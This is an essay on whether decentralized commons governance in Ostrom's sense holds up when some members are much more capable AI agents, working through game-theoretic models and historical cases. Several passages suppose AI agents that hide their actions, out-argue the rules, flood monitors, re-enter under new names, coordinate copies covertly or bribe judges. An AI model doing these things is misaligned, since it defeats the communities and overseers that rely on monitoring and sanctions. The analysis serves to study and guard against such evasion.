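# Can Decentralized Self-Governance Hold When Some Participants Are Vastly More Capable AI Agents?

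## Commons, self-governance and what a capable AI participant changes

In decentralized self-governance, the members of a group make their own rules, monitor one another and punish violations, and no central authority can compel them. The best-studied examples involve commons, which are resources that many people share. One is the summer pasture above Törbel, a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais.

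The anthropologist Robert Netting studied the village of Törbel, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom made it the first case in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Its legal documents go back to 1224, and in 1483 the residents founded an association to regulate the pasture, the forests and the waste land. An outsider who bought a field there got no grazing rights, since only existing holders could admit a new member. A 1517 rule let each citizen send no more cows up to the pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official enforced it and kept half of the fines. Cheating was hard because all the cows went up to the herdsmen together, and someone counted them immediately to determine how much cheese each family would get. Netting found the rule still in force in the 1970s, on meadows that had stayed productive for centuries.

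A pasture like this is a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people out and the grass one cow eats is gone for the next. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), contrasts such resources with private goods like clothing, where exclusion is easy, and with public goods like weather forecasts, which one person can use without leaving less for others. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) lists mainframe computers and the Internet as common-pool resources, alongside forests and irrigation canals.

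### Hardin's prediction and Ostrom's reply

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to all, where each herdsman tries to keep as many cattle as possible. The owner of an extra animal gets the whole benefit but bears only a share of the damage. Suppose ten herders use the pasture, and one more cow is worth 100 francs to its owner but costs the ten of them together 200 francs in lost grazing. The owner gains 100 francs and loses 20, so he adds the cow. If all ten follow the same reasoning, each gains 100 francs and loses 200. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all", and many readers inferred that only private ownership or government control could save a shared resource.

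Ostrom objected partly that Hardin had described an open-access resource rather than a commons. His pasture has no members or rules, unlike Törbel's, which has plenty of both. Hardin later moved towards this view, narrowing his claim in 1998 to the "unmanaged commons" (Zhou and Ianchenko, 2026, *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*).

Ostrom also objected to portraying users as trapped. Economists often modelled the commons as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two suspects does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. She pointed out that investigators keep the prisoners apart on purpose, whereas herders can talk to each other and change the rules. She thought the model predicted rather well where users do not know one another and cannot communicate effectively.

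Making and enforcing rules takes time, and everyone benefits whether or not they helped, so a herder too selfish to limit his own herd should also be too selfish to monitor other people's. Yet the users in Ostrom's long-lasting cases did monitor each other, and the youngest of those institutions was more than 100 years old. These cases show that self-governance is feasible, though Ostrom cautioned that they don't show it is likely.

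### The eight design principles

Ostrom first looked for particular rules that successful communities had in common, and had to give up. Her group's case studies contained 27 kinds of rule about who could enter and 112 about who could take what, and the ones that went with success differed from place to place. The regularities lay at a more general level. She called them design principles, and later wondered whether "best practices" would have confused fewer people. There are eight:

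1. Boundaries are clear, so that everyone knows where the resource ends and who may draw on it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what each user owes is in proportion to what that user gets.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Those who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Sanctions are graduated: they start small and grow with the seriousness and repetition of the offence.
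6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, close to home.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, users organise its governance in layers, with small bodies nested inside larger ones.

A review of more than 100 later studies found that about two-thirds supported the list. The first, fourth and fifth principles matter most here, because keeping order from day to day depends on them.

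Boundaries come first because nobody will look after a pasture if strangers can take the benefits. Ostrom argues that when anyone may enter, users lose whatever grass they leave for later, so they treat the future as worth almost nothing and take what is there. A closed boundary also lets members identify an intruder and act. It is not enough alone, since a fixed set of members can still ruin the pasture themselves.

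Many theorists saw monitoring as the weak point of self-governance, because one person does the work and everyone benefits. Ostrom found that well-made rules make monitoring worthwhile for the person doing it. On canals where farmers take water in turn, the next farmer waits by the gate for the present one to finish, so each stops the other from cheating without extra effort. Elsewhere, communities reward the work. Guards on the Spanish canals keep part of the fines, and the users can dismiss a guard who slacks. Monitors also learn whether other people are keeping the rules, which is useful to them.

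That last piece of information is valuable because most users follow the rules only as long as they believe others do too. Ostrom called this "quasi-voluntary compliance", a term she borrowed from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who had used it to describe taxpayers. People pay their taxes willingly when they believe that others are paying, and they believe this partly because evaders face coercion.

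### Why sanctions start small

Conditional obedience explains why the fines in Ostrom's cases were so surprisingly low. They were rarely more than a small fraction of what a rule-breaker could gain, although she calls Törbel's "substantial". A Spanish farmer who stole water in a dry season might save an entire crop, so if the fine worked only as a price, he would pay it and steal again.

A small fine shows the offender that somebody noticed, and that a neighbour who tried the same thing would probably be caught too. This makes it easier for him to believe that most people comply. He also loses some of his reputation for reliability among people he will deal with for the rest of his life. A heavy fine could do harm at this stage, because many first offenders are ordinarily honest people in trouble, and it may leave them resentful and less willing to obey next time. The neighbour who imposes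 the fine also has a reason to keep it small, since he may be the one in trouble next year.

A user who repeatedly breaks the rules threatens everyone's belief that most others comply, so the penalties escalate, eventually to banishment. Ostrom thought escalating penalties might well work better than one large fine when those who punish know a lot about the offender's circumstances and the damage an excessive penalty could do.

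Two Japanese examples show how far communities adjust enforcement in a crisis. In one village during the depression of the 1930s, nearly everybody cut wood illegally at night, and inspectors who saw it kept quiet because they knew the need was real and expected it to pass. In Shiwa, during a severe drought, a single broken dike could have greatly harmed other farmers, so all the adult men patrolled together every night, watching one another, until the emergency was over.

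### The state in the background

All of this happened within a state. Törbel's pasture association sits inside a village, a canton and a federation, all of which accept it as legitimate. Ostrom reports only that, in her long-lived cases, no outside authority was present enough to play any part in enforcing the rules from day to day. The seventh principle is that governments should leave room for local rules. Otherwise, a fisher who dislikes a catch limit can get an official to overturn it. The eighth covers problems too large for one group, such as maintaining a main canal that feeds many smaller ones.

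According to Ostrom, governments can also help self-governing communities by supplying accurate information about the resource, providing places to resolve conflicts, and backing up local monitoring and sanctions. Groundwater pumpers around Los Angeles, whose wells she studied early in her career, formed voluntary associations, sued in the courts and set up special public districts. A community that included AI agents would still have courts and police, and each agent's operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs it and can answer for it, would still be subject to them. It is uncertain whether the members could keep doing the everyday work of governing themselves or would need a central enforcer to do it.

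### How an AI agent differs from a neighbour

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, on behalf of a user or an organisation. It can differ from the people around it in at least four ways, and an agent may differ in some of these ways but not others.

The first is power, meaning how much a participant can take and how much harm it can do or withstand. An agent's power comes mostly from the money, access and machines its operator gives it. Human commons have unequal members too, and trouble tends to start when the powerful members do not need the resource. Ostrom gives the example of inshore fisheries, where local people live off the stock and industrial fleets can fish somewhere else. The fleets may care more about this year's profit than about whether the fish last.

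A participant with no special rights and no money can still be better at planning, persuading or finding gaps in rules. Rules always have gaps, even when they sound precise. Ostrom gives the example of a rule that each irrigator must send one individual for one day to clean the canals, and asks whether a child counts and whether four hours is a day. A village can argue out such questions when a few people push self-serving readings. A very skilled agent could produce a plausible reading of this kind for every rule, and argue for it better than its neighbours could argue against it.

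Differences in information concern what each participant can observe, conceal or misreport. Cows on a mountain are hard to hide, but an AI agent might read every public record the community keeps while others can't see its plans or dealings. Private knowledge also causes problems among people. The economists Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins, whose work Ostrom cites, argued that it can make users unwilling to accept cuts until the resource is already considerably damaged.

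Volume or speed alone can also overwhelm monitoring, without any cleverness. Törbel's official can count the cows because they arrive together, once a summer. If they arrived by the thousand at all hours, he could not count them, even if every owner were honest and within quota.

An operator can also copy an agent, or close its account and restart it under a new name. Copies could give one participant extra votes in a community that allots one vote per member, and a new name erases a bad reputation. People use false names online too, but they can't take on a new identity in a village where everyone knows them. Communities that meet only online already exclude people by proxy. In 2021, the leaders of the Linux software project barred every University of Minnesota email address after researchers there deliberately submitted faulty code. Such a ban works only as long as addresses are harder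 to replace than agents.

The AI agents of late 2026 are still worse than people at some work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested leading models on the regular work of their research organisation, Epoch AI. The two best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, where 100% would mean that a task was safe to hand over. They did better on well-defined work such as coding and worse on tasks that called for judgement, although Epoch has already handed over part of its routine chart-making. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these successors also fell short of the standard for employees. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, with important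 gaps. A community that deals with such an agent today therefore has a participant that is very fast, expert at some things and unreliable at others.

Each of the three everyday principles relies on a rough equality between members. These equalities follow from Ostrom's account of why the practices work, though she does not list them as conditions.

| Principle | Rough equality it assumes | How an AI agent could upset it |
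|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | The group can recognise a member and exclude one | A copy, or the same agent under a new name, comes back in |
| Monitoring | Neighbours can see a breach and tell that it is one | The agent hides its actions, exploits a rule too subtly to follow, or acts too often for people to check |
| Graduated sanctions | A penalty hurts the offender, and the offender cannot easily retaliate | The operator can absorb any local fine, or the agent has no lasting reputation to lose |

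The three depend on one another, so the damage from one failure depends on which one fails. If the only problem is that an agent is too rich for fines to deter it, the other participants can still see what it does and expel it. If it can return the next day under another name, expulsion achieves nothing, and the threat of expulsion no longer backs the smaller penalties.

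## Theory: when the strong have reason to keep the rules

The idea that rules among people rest on a rough equality of strength is much older than the study of commons. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes observed that the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, through a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thought minds were even more equal than bodies, because practical judgement comes from experience, and people who spend equal time on the same things gain about equal amounts of it. He made an exception for science, which he thought very few people had.

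Hobbes thought this equality was dangerous. If anyone can hope to seize what anyone else has, everyone has reason to strike first, so he concluded that people with no common power over them live in a state of war. Villages like Törbel avoided this, with little help from higher authorities in enforcing their rules day to day. But shared vulnerability also gives even the strongest a reason to want peace, since without peace nobody is safe, "how strong or wise soever he be". An AI agent is not vulnerable in the same way. Its neighbours cannot kill it if its operator can restart it, and an agent that runs as many copies at once can gather experience much faster than one person can.

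The philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), considered what would happen without that equality. He held that rules of property exist only because they are useful to the people who live under them. He imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, and could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Humans should treat them gently, he thought, but would owe them no justice, and the creatures would keep their possessions only as long as humans let them. Hume would not call this a society, because society "supposes a degree of equality". A later commentary, *Hume on Resentment*, notes that the creatures are rational enough to obey orders and to resent their position, but they don't help make the conventions or benefit from them.

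In a community with a vastly more capable AI agent, the people might be in the position of Hume's creatures. Hume makes the moral claim that the weak have no rights, and he predicts that only goodwill would restrain the strong. A reader can reject the moral claim and still accept the prediction. An agent might have goodwill, depending on how its developers trained it. The models below assume it has none, to test whether self-interest would be enough to restrain it.

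Hume's other examples suggest how complete the inequality has to be. He wrote that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, but that women could commonly break up the men's alliance by charm. The example has aged badly, but it shows that people who would lose a fight may still have something the strong want.

### When keeping the rules pays

Game theorists make this precise with repeated games, in which the same participants meet round after round, as herders do every summer. Suppose one participant considers breaking the rules once for an immediate gain, *g*. The others catch the breach with probability *p*, and if they do, they impose a loss, *L*, on the offender in every later round, for instance by keeping its cows off the pasture.

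Later losses weigh less than immediate ones, partly because people are impatient and partly because the relationship may end first. The discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much less. With *d* = 0.9, a loss of 10 in the next round counts as 9 today, and the same loss a round later counts as 8.1. Added up over all future rounds, the loss is

*L* × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

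The offender suffers this only if the others catch it, so a purely self-interested participant complies when

*g* ≤ *p* × *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

With *d* = 0.9, the last factor is 9. The following invented numbers show how easily the result can change.

| Case | Gain *g* | Chance of being caught *p* | Later loss per round *L* | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 18 | Complies |
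| Larger gain | 30 | 0.5 | 4 | 18 | Breaks the rule |
| Poorer monitoring | 10 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.6 | Breaks the rule |
| Smaller later loss | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | Breaks the rule |
| Larger gain, better monitoring | 30 | 0.9 | 4 | 32.4 | Complies |

The advantages an AI agent may have affect different parts of the condition. Power raises *g*, because a participant with more machines can take more at once, and it lowers *L* if the participant can do without the resource. Skill and private information mostly lower *p*. The last row of the table shows that a community can make up for a member's greater power by watching more closely, but only if that member is not also good at hiding what it does.

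*p* also falls as a member takes more actions. If the neighbours have time to check 50 actions a week and a member takes 100, they'll examine any given action with probability 0.5. If the member takes 500, the probability falls to 0.1, which is the third row of the table. The same condition applies to repeated breaches, because a member who plans to cheat in every round until somebody notices gains only if a single breach would also have benefited them.

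An agent that can return under a new name escapes most of *L*. If it loses its place for only one round, the expected loss in the starting case is 0.5 × 4 × 0.9, or 1.8, well below the gain of 10. The community could make newcomers wait eight rounds before using the resource, which would raise the expected loss to about 10.3, barely enough to deter the breach, but honest newcomers would have to wait too.

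The low fines in Ostrom's cases are only part of *L*. The rest is lost reputation and heavier penalties for a second offence, and an agent that changes its name would escape both.

Satisfying the condition does not guarantee order, either. If everyone expects the others to ignore breaches, nobody has reason to fear committing one, and this expectation is as self-fulfilling as the expectation that breaches will be punished. The condition establishes whether a community that already has working rules can keep them when a member cares only about its own payoff.

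### Who will punish the strong

So far *L* has been a fixed number, which assumes that sanctions are automatic. In a self-governing group, some neighbour has to impose them, and he has reason to do so only if the benefits to him outweigh the drawbacks, including the risk that the offender retaliates.

Suppose that a working set of rules is worth 1 per round to each herder, or 9 in all at the same discount factor. Helping to impose a sanction takes time and trouble worth 2. An ordinary offender retaliates one time in five and does damage worth 20, so the expected damage is 4. The total of 6 is less than 9, so the herder takes part. If the offender could do damage worth 100, the total would be 22, and the herder would not take part. The offender's *L* is then zero in practice, whatever penalty the rules prescribe. Greater power thus makes breaches more profitable and also deters the people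 who would punish them.

Hobbes's "confederacy" is one remedy. If ten herders act together and an ordinary offender can retaliate against only one, each faces a tenth of the danger. Even the damage of 100 then adds only 2 to each herder's expected loss, so all ten have reason to join. Volume also matters here, because an AI agent that can act against ten people as easily as against one removes this protection.

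Acting together creates a different problem, because the herder counts the full value of 9 only if the sanction would fail without him. In a large group, each member can usually leave the sanction to the others. Communities deal with this partly by paying enforcers, as the Spanish irrigators did when they let guards keep part of the fines. Zanarone and Aldashev model a society where several strong individuals hold coercive power. Everyone pays taxes to a ruler who only coordinates, and the ruler pays the powerful to punish any of their peers who break the law. A community with several strong AI agents under different operators could try something similar if the agents did not collude, but a community with only one such agent would have no comparable enforcer to hire.

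### Judges without police

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, worked out how a group might solve these problems when no one can compel anyone else. They drew on the Law Merchant, a private commercial code that governed most trade in Europe by the end of the eleventh century. At the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants often brought samples and exchanged promises to deliver more goods of the same quality. A dishonest seller could be far away before the buyer found out, and the Law Merchant's judges could do little to a trader who had already gone home.

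The model treats each trade as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two honest traders earn 1 each, two cheats earn nothing, and a trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1 at the partner's expense. If everyone knows how everyone else has behaved, honesty can survive even if no two traders ever meet again, because a cheat's next partner will punish him. In this game the punisher does so by cheating him in return, and loses nothing by it. A trader who lets a known cheat off also becomes a target himself, so he would have a reason to punish even if he lost something by doing so.

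Long-distance merchants could not know so much about each other. Milgrom and colleagues therefore consider the opposite extreme, where traders never meet the same person twice and learn nothing about a partner's past. Everybody then cheats every time. Adding a judge who keeps records can restore honest trade:

1. Before a trade, each merchant may pay a fee to ask the judge whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
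2. The two merchants trade, honestly or not.
3. A merchant who has been cheated may bring a complaint, at some cost, but only if he paid for the enquiry beforehand.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages. Nobody can force the offender to pay.
5. An unpaid judgment goes on the record, and merchants who ask about the offender from then on refuse to deal with him.

Checking a partner's record helps deter cheating against everyone, so each merchant would rather save the enquiry fee and let others check. The system would fail if they all did this. But a merchant who doesn't enquire loses the right to complain, so he has a selfish reason to pay the fee, which goes to the judge.

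The condition for honest trade closely resembles the one for the herders. The extra profit from cheating must be no greater than the value of future honest trade, after deducting the enquiry fee from each round. This condition has no *p* because the judge in the model always discovers the truth. The damages must also be large enough to deter cheating and to make a complaint worth bringing, but small enough that the offender would rather pay than give up trading.

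One of the paper's examples shows how much temptation the system can withstand. Cheating pays 7 and honesty pays 1, so a trader gains 6 by cheating. The enquiry costs a third of the honest profit, which leaves two-thirds per trade. With a discount factor of 0.9, future trade is worth nine times that, which is also 6. Honesty therefore only just holds, but it does so without police, even though complaining costs three times the honest profit and half the value of any damages is lost in the transfer.

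A rich participant might prefer to corrupt the judge. Milgrom and colleagues analyse a judge who demands bribes from honest traders and threatens to report false judgments against them. Refusing can be a trader's best reply if the trader expects that paying once will lead to further demands. The judge then loses a fee and gains nothing. They found it harder to rule out bribes from a trader who has an unpaid judgment and wants it hidden, because both the trader and the judge can profit. An AI agent with much to gain from a clean record would be in this trader's position.

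The system also depends on the size of the fair. A merchant could cheat at a small fair and go back to Champagne, where his rights were intact, and the model does not explain how news of his dishonesty would get there. Online communities have the same weakness, because an agent expelled from one can continue elsewhere if that community does not share the reason.

The model is open to serious dispute as history. Edwards and Ogilvie's *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012) finds that public institutions, rather than a private system, enforced contracts at the fairs, and it attributes both the rise and the decline of the fairs to the policies of the public authorities. Even the original paper says that the fairs controlled who came and went and locked up merchants caught cheating. This doesn't affect the mathematics, but it makes Champagne poor evidence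 that merchants ever used such a system without force behind it.

Milgrom and colleagues also explain why states took over enforcement. A state can seize the property of someone who refuses to pay, so traders no longer need to check every partner's record. On their account, central enforcement was mainly a cheaper way to do what traders could already do. Keeping everyone informed costs more as the volume of dealings grows, and AI agents could increase that volume enormously.

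### Agreeing on what counts as cheating

Models of this kind usually assume that everyone can recognize cheating, but in real disputes it is less clear whether someone cheated. Suppose a seller earns 4 per round from each of two regular buyers and can save 6 by cutting corners on one delivery. If only the injured buyer stays away for the next round, the seller loses 4, which is worth 3.6 today at a discount factor of 0.9, so cutting corners is profitable. If both buyers stay away, the loss is worth 7.2 today, which is more than the seller saves.

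The second buyer can't tell whether the first has a real grievance or is just fussy, and the seller can't predict what will offend either of them. They need a shared way to sort wrongful deliveries from acceptable ones. A council of elders, a court with no officers, or a public record of past decisions could provide this, even with no power to punish.

It also gives the uninjured buyer a reason to join the boycott. If she keeps buying after a delivery that breaks the rules, the seller and the other buyer will conclude that there will be no more joint boycotts, and she'll have no protection when she is the one wronged. She is therefore better off going without the goods for one round, as long as the common rules match her own idea of wrongdoing often enough.

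A skilled AI agent could weaken a boycott without hiding anything, by offering a plausible defence for every breach. Boycotts work because each participant can interpret the others' behaviour, and these defences make that harder. When one buyer stays away and the other keeps trading with the agent, nobody can tell whether the second has abandoned the boycott or honestly accepted the agent's defence. A few such cases may do no harm, but with enough of them the threat of joint action is no longer believable. An authority that settles doubtful cases quickly would limit the problem, but the agent could then focus on persuading that authority.

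By the same reasoning, the rules must offer something to every participant whose help is needed for punishment, or those participants will stop helping. The rules can leave out everyone else. If two nobles are enough to ruin a dishonest seller, the rules can ignore what he does to peasants. This is close to Hume's prediction, but here protection depends on being needed for punishment rather than on strength in general. If AI agents could enforce rules on one another without human help, a community might keep order very well under rules that don't protect the people in it.

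### Trading with stronger raiders

A boycott is useless against someone who can take what he wants by force. Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, points out that theories of trade without government mostly deal with fraud, where the cheat is no stronger than the victim. Refusing to deal with a violent neighbour works if he stays put and the weaker side can move away, but it fails if the strong can travel and the weak can't, because the raiders can return whatever the victims decide.

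The farmers, hunters and gatherers of inland west central Africa were in this position in the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans of middlemen, typically 70 or 80 people strong, came from the coast for ivory, rubber and beeswax. The middlemen controlled the supply of firearms, and the villages were mostly open and undefended. Yet the two sides traded peacefully on a large scale. By the end of the century, producers in the remote interior were exporting close to 4 million dollars' worth of legitimate goods a year through Angola.

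Leeson's explanation begins with how much the villagers kept in store. In an invented example that follows the order of payoffs in his model, a caravan gets 12 from plundering a full storehouse, 10 from trading for its contents and 6 from staying at home. The caravan therefore plunders a full storehouse. If the villagers produce only enough to live on, plundering them brings in perhaps 3, which is less than the caravan gets by staying at home, so it doesn't come. The villagers are then safe, but they lose the gains from trade.

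Credit solved this problem. The caravan handed over its cloth, tobacco and alcohol first, and the villagers collected the ivory or rubber afterwards. There was little to steal when the caravan arrived, because the villagers had not yet collected these goods. They soon used up what they had received, so the caravan couldn't take that back either. Trade on credit brings the caravan its 10 only after a delay, but with a discount factor above 0.6, this is still worth more than the 6 it gets at home.

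Debt also gave the stronger side a reason to protect the weaker one, since dead debtors could not deliver the rubber they owed. The villagers had good reason to stay in debt, and one European traveller reported that traders waited months or even years for their debtors to settle. The villagers could not change *p* or *L* in the compliance condition, but they kept the raiders peaceful by cutting *g*, the gain from a breach, to almost nothing.

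Communities with wealth in livestock or slaves could not do this so easily, because a caravan can drive off cattle and march people away. If plunder is worth 8, only a caravan with a discount factor above 0.8 will prefer to trade. These communities demanded tribute before they would trade. A caravan with a discount factor of 0.9 values the trade at 9, so it would pay up to 1 in tribute. Tribute did not stop impatient caravans from plundering, but it partly compensated the communities for their losses.

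The timing fits this explanation. Credit agreements rarely appear in records from the first half of the century, when caravans mainly wanted slaves. They became common as ivory, rubber and wax replaced slaves in the trade, after the bans on the Angolan slave trade in 1836 and on slavery itself in 1858. Leeson relies on reports by about 20 European travellers, who could describe the practices they saw but could not count the villages that caravans had destroyed. The result was also hardly self-governance, since the villagers had secured a bargain with people they could not punish.

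The bargain rested on mutual dependence, since the caravans needed the villagers' labour and could not easily replace it. It is much less certain that very advanced AI agents would depend on people in a comparable way. For today's agents, Leeson's approach suggests giving a powerful participant access to a resource in small amounts as it contributes, so that it never has much to gain from a sudden grab. That is difficult where the resource is a stock that already exists, such as a forest or an archive.

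### Whether skill alone is enough to exploit

The caravans had guns, but a participant's only advantage could be that it plays the game better. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. For decades, researchers thought of the repeated version mainly as a setting where reciprocity leads to fairness. Then in 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that let one player extort the other, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts.

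An extortioner fixes the relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. With an extortion factor of 3, every point that the partner earns above 1, the score for mutual defection, comes with three such points for the extortioner. One strategy that achieves this looks only at the previous round:

- After both cooperated, it cooperates again with probability 11/13.
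- After it cooperated and the partner defected, it cooperates with probability 1/2.
- After it defected and the partner cooperated, it cooperates with probability 7/26.
- After both defected, it always defects.

The more the partner cooperates, the more it scores, so a partner who cares only about points will end up cooperating all the time. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 41/11 points (about 3.73), while the partner averages 21/11 (about 1.91). The extortioner gets more than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation, and the partner still gets more than the 1 point it would get by refusing to cooperate. With an extortion factor of 1, according to *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks*, the strategy is tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move.

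This kind of extortion doesn't take much intelligence. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* describes it as counter-intuitive that a strategy with a memory of only one round can exert so much control. The extortioner's advantage is that it sticks to its policy while its partner keeps adjusting. An AI agent could well be better than a person at doing this for thousands of rounds, but a very simple program could do it too.

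A partner can be equally stubborn and refuse to cooperate. The partner then loses about 0.91 points per round, while the extortioner loses about 2.73, three times as much, so an extortioner that can learn has a strong reason to offer better terms. *Outlearning extortioners* calls such partners "unbending" and argues that they can foster fairness. People in laboratory games often do refuse, although *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that extortion succeeded in long games against people who knew their opponent was a computer.

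Extortioners also do badly against each other. If each insists on three times the other's surplus, neither can have any surplus, so both earn 1 point, while two cooperators earn 3 each. As extortion spreads through a population, extortioners meet each other more often and their scores fall. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) reports that, in theoretical studies of evolving populations, extortionate strategies exist in almost any setting but "almost never evolve". A community can still suffer from one extortioner, even if the strategy would never take over.

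Most of those studies gave the players equal options. Hilbe and colleagues analyzed a game in which one player can also replace its partners, with payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. In a game between equals, a player can always secure at least 10 cents a round by defecting, so no stable outcome can leave anyone with less on average. If the stronger player can replace a partner with someone who is waiting, the partner's guaranteed minimum falls to 0, because a dropped partner gets nothing. Fair outcomes can still be stable, but so can outcomes in which the stronger player defects nearly every time and its partners always cooperate. No player, however clever, could achieve that degree of exploitation in the equal game. In the accompanying experiment, many players used the power to replace partners to exploit them.

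More elaborate strategies do bring some benefit. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, tested 164 strategies in simulated evolving populations. Those with long memories and sophisticated behaviour did better than many that are strong in two-player contests. Some of the strategies they trained also evolved a "handshake", a pattern of moves by which copies recognise each other, which helped them keep other strategies out. Copies of one AI agent in a community might find each other in a similar way, and the other members would have trouble noticing. But Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments of this game and found none that did well in all kinds of setting.

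The game theorist Elchanan Ben-Porath proved a more general limit in 1993. He studied zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, between players who must use finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's reply determines the next state. A machine with more states can remember more and follow more complicated plans. Ben-Porath showed that, for large machines, the bigger one gains no lasting advantage unless its number of states is exponential in the smaller one's, so having ten times as many states, or even the square of the smaller machine's number, isn't enough.

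The reason is easiest to see in matching pennies, where one player tries to match the other's choice of heads or tails. The player with the smaller machine picks a long sequence at random and builds a machine that plays it. To exploit the pattern, the bigger machine must identify which sequence it is facing. With 100 states there are 2 to the power of 100 possible sequences, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. A moderately larger machine can't keep track of so many, so it does little better than guessing.

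This suggests that a weaker mind can protect itself against a much stronger one, but the protection is narrow. It comes from unpredictability, and a community that shares a pasture can't enforce its rules at random, since members follow rules partly because they believe others will too. A zero-sum game also has no gains from cooperation, so neither side can threaten to withdraw cooperation or use it to extort the other.

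The automata also play a game with a fixed set of moves. Each makes one move per round and sees every move the other makes, so neither can win by speed or concealment. They can't form alliances because there are only two of them. In a real commons, a skilled participant can look for an action the rules don't mention, or persuade the others to adopt a rule that suits it. The number of states in an automaton does not measure either ability.

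## Field studies of human commons with unequal members

Ostrom drew her eight principles mainly from communities that had lasted, so other researchers had to check whether the communities that failed were missing them. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked this against 91 studies published after her book. The two-thirds figure above comes from an earlier version of that review.

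Two people scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive), and the lower score stood if they disagreed. The average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical works averaged only 2.33, so theoretical arguments accounted for much of the criticism.

The review also looked at 77 individual cases. For each one, Cox and colleagues recorded whether the community had managed its resource well over the long term or had clearly failed, and which principles it followed. They split three of the eight principles in two, which made eleven. These are the results for the ones that matter most here:

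| Principle | Successes that had it | Failures that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Somebody monitors | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |

More than a third of the failures had monitors, but only one is recorded as having monitors who answered to the users. In the Jylachitti forest in Nepal, villagers hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, another Nepalese forest, local authorities paid the guards and the villagers did not supervise them, and overcutting was becoming a problem by the end of the study. A community that let a powerful AI agent's operator supply its monitoring software would be more like Dhulikhel than Jylachitti.

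The totals in the table vary because many case studies never mention a given principle. Only 36 of the 77 cases could be used to assess graduated sanctions. A second person coded every study but not every case, and when the reviewers' impression differed from the original author's, they used the author's. All three reviewers worked at Ostrom's university, and she commented on the manuscript.

It is also hard to tell cause from effect. One of the statistical studies in the review covered 95 community forests in India and found that forests with guards were in worse condition. Its explanation was that villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. Elsewhere, the same problem could make the principles look more effective than they are, since a community that gets on well may find it easier both to write good rules and to look after its forest.

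### Combinations of principles

Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, went back to 69 of these cases: 25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries. Teams of three coded each case again, with a stricter definition of success that required the resource to be in good condition and the users to be free of serious conflict and distrust. By that standard, 39 cases succeeded and 30 failed. The successes had 8.7 of the eleven principles on average, and the failures had 4.3.

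They then used qualitative comparative analysis, which represents each case as a list of principles that are present or absent, to find the combinations that lead to success. No single principle was enough. The two that best separated successes from failures were rules that fit local conditions and a fair proportion between what users put in and what they take out. Graduated sanctions were the next best.

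The method needs complete lists, and only 27 of the 69 cases had them. Baggio and colleagues therefore ran it twice more on all the cases, first counting every gap as an absent principle and then as a present one. The combinations linked to success changed enough that they warned against treating any of them as a general recipe. They also found that their coding of the same cases often differed from that of Cox and colleagues, which is a little worrying for both reviews.

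Neither review tested whether the principles still work when some members are much stronger than others. Cox and colleagues do report a relevant objection from the political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor, who argued that each of Ostrom's successful cases was a "community of mutually vulnerable actors" and that this shared trait was more basic than the principles. On this view, mutual vulnerability explains why some groups follow the principles, and a group without it could adopt all eight and still fail. Cox and colleagues agree that the principles are incomplete, though they don't think this undermines the evidence for them.

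### Farmers at the two ends of a canal

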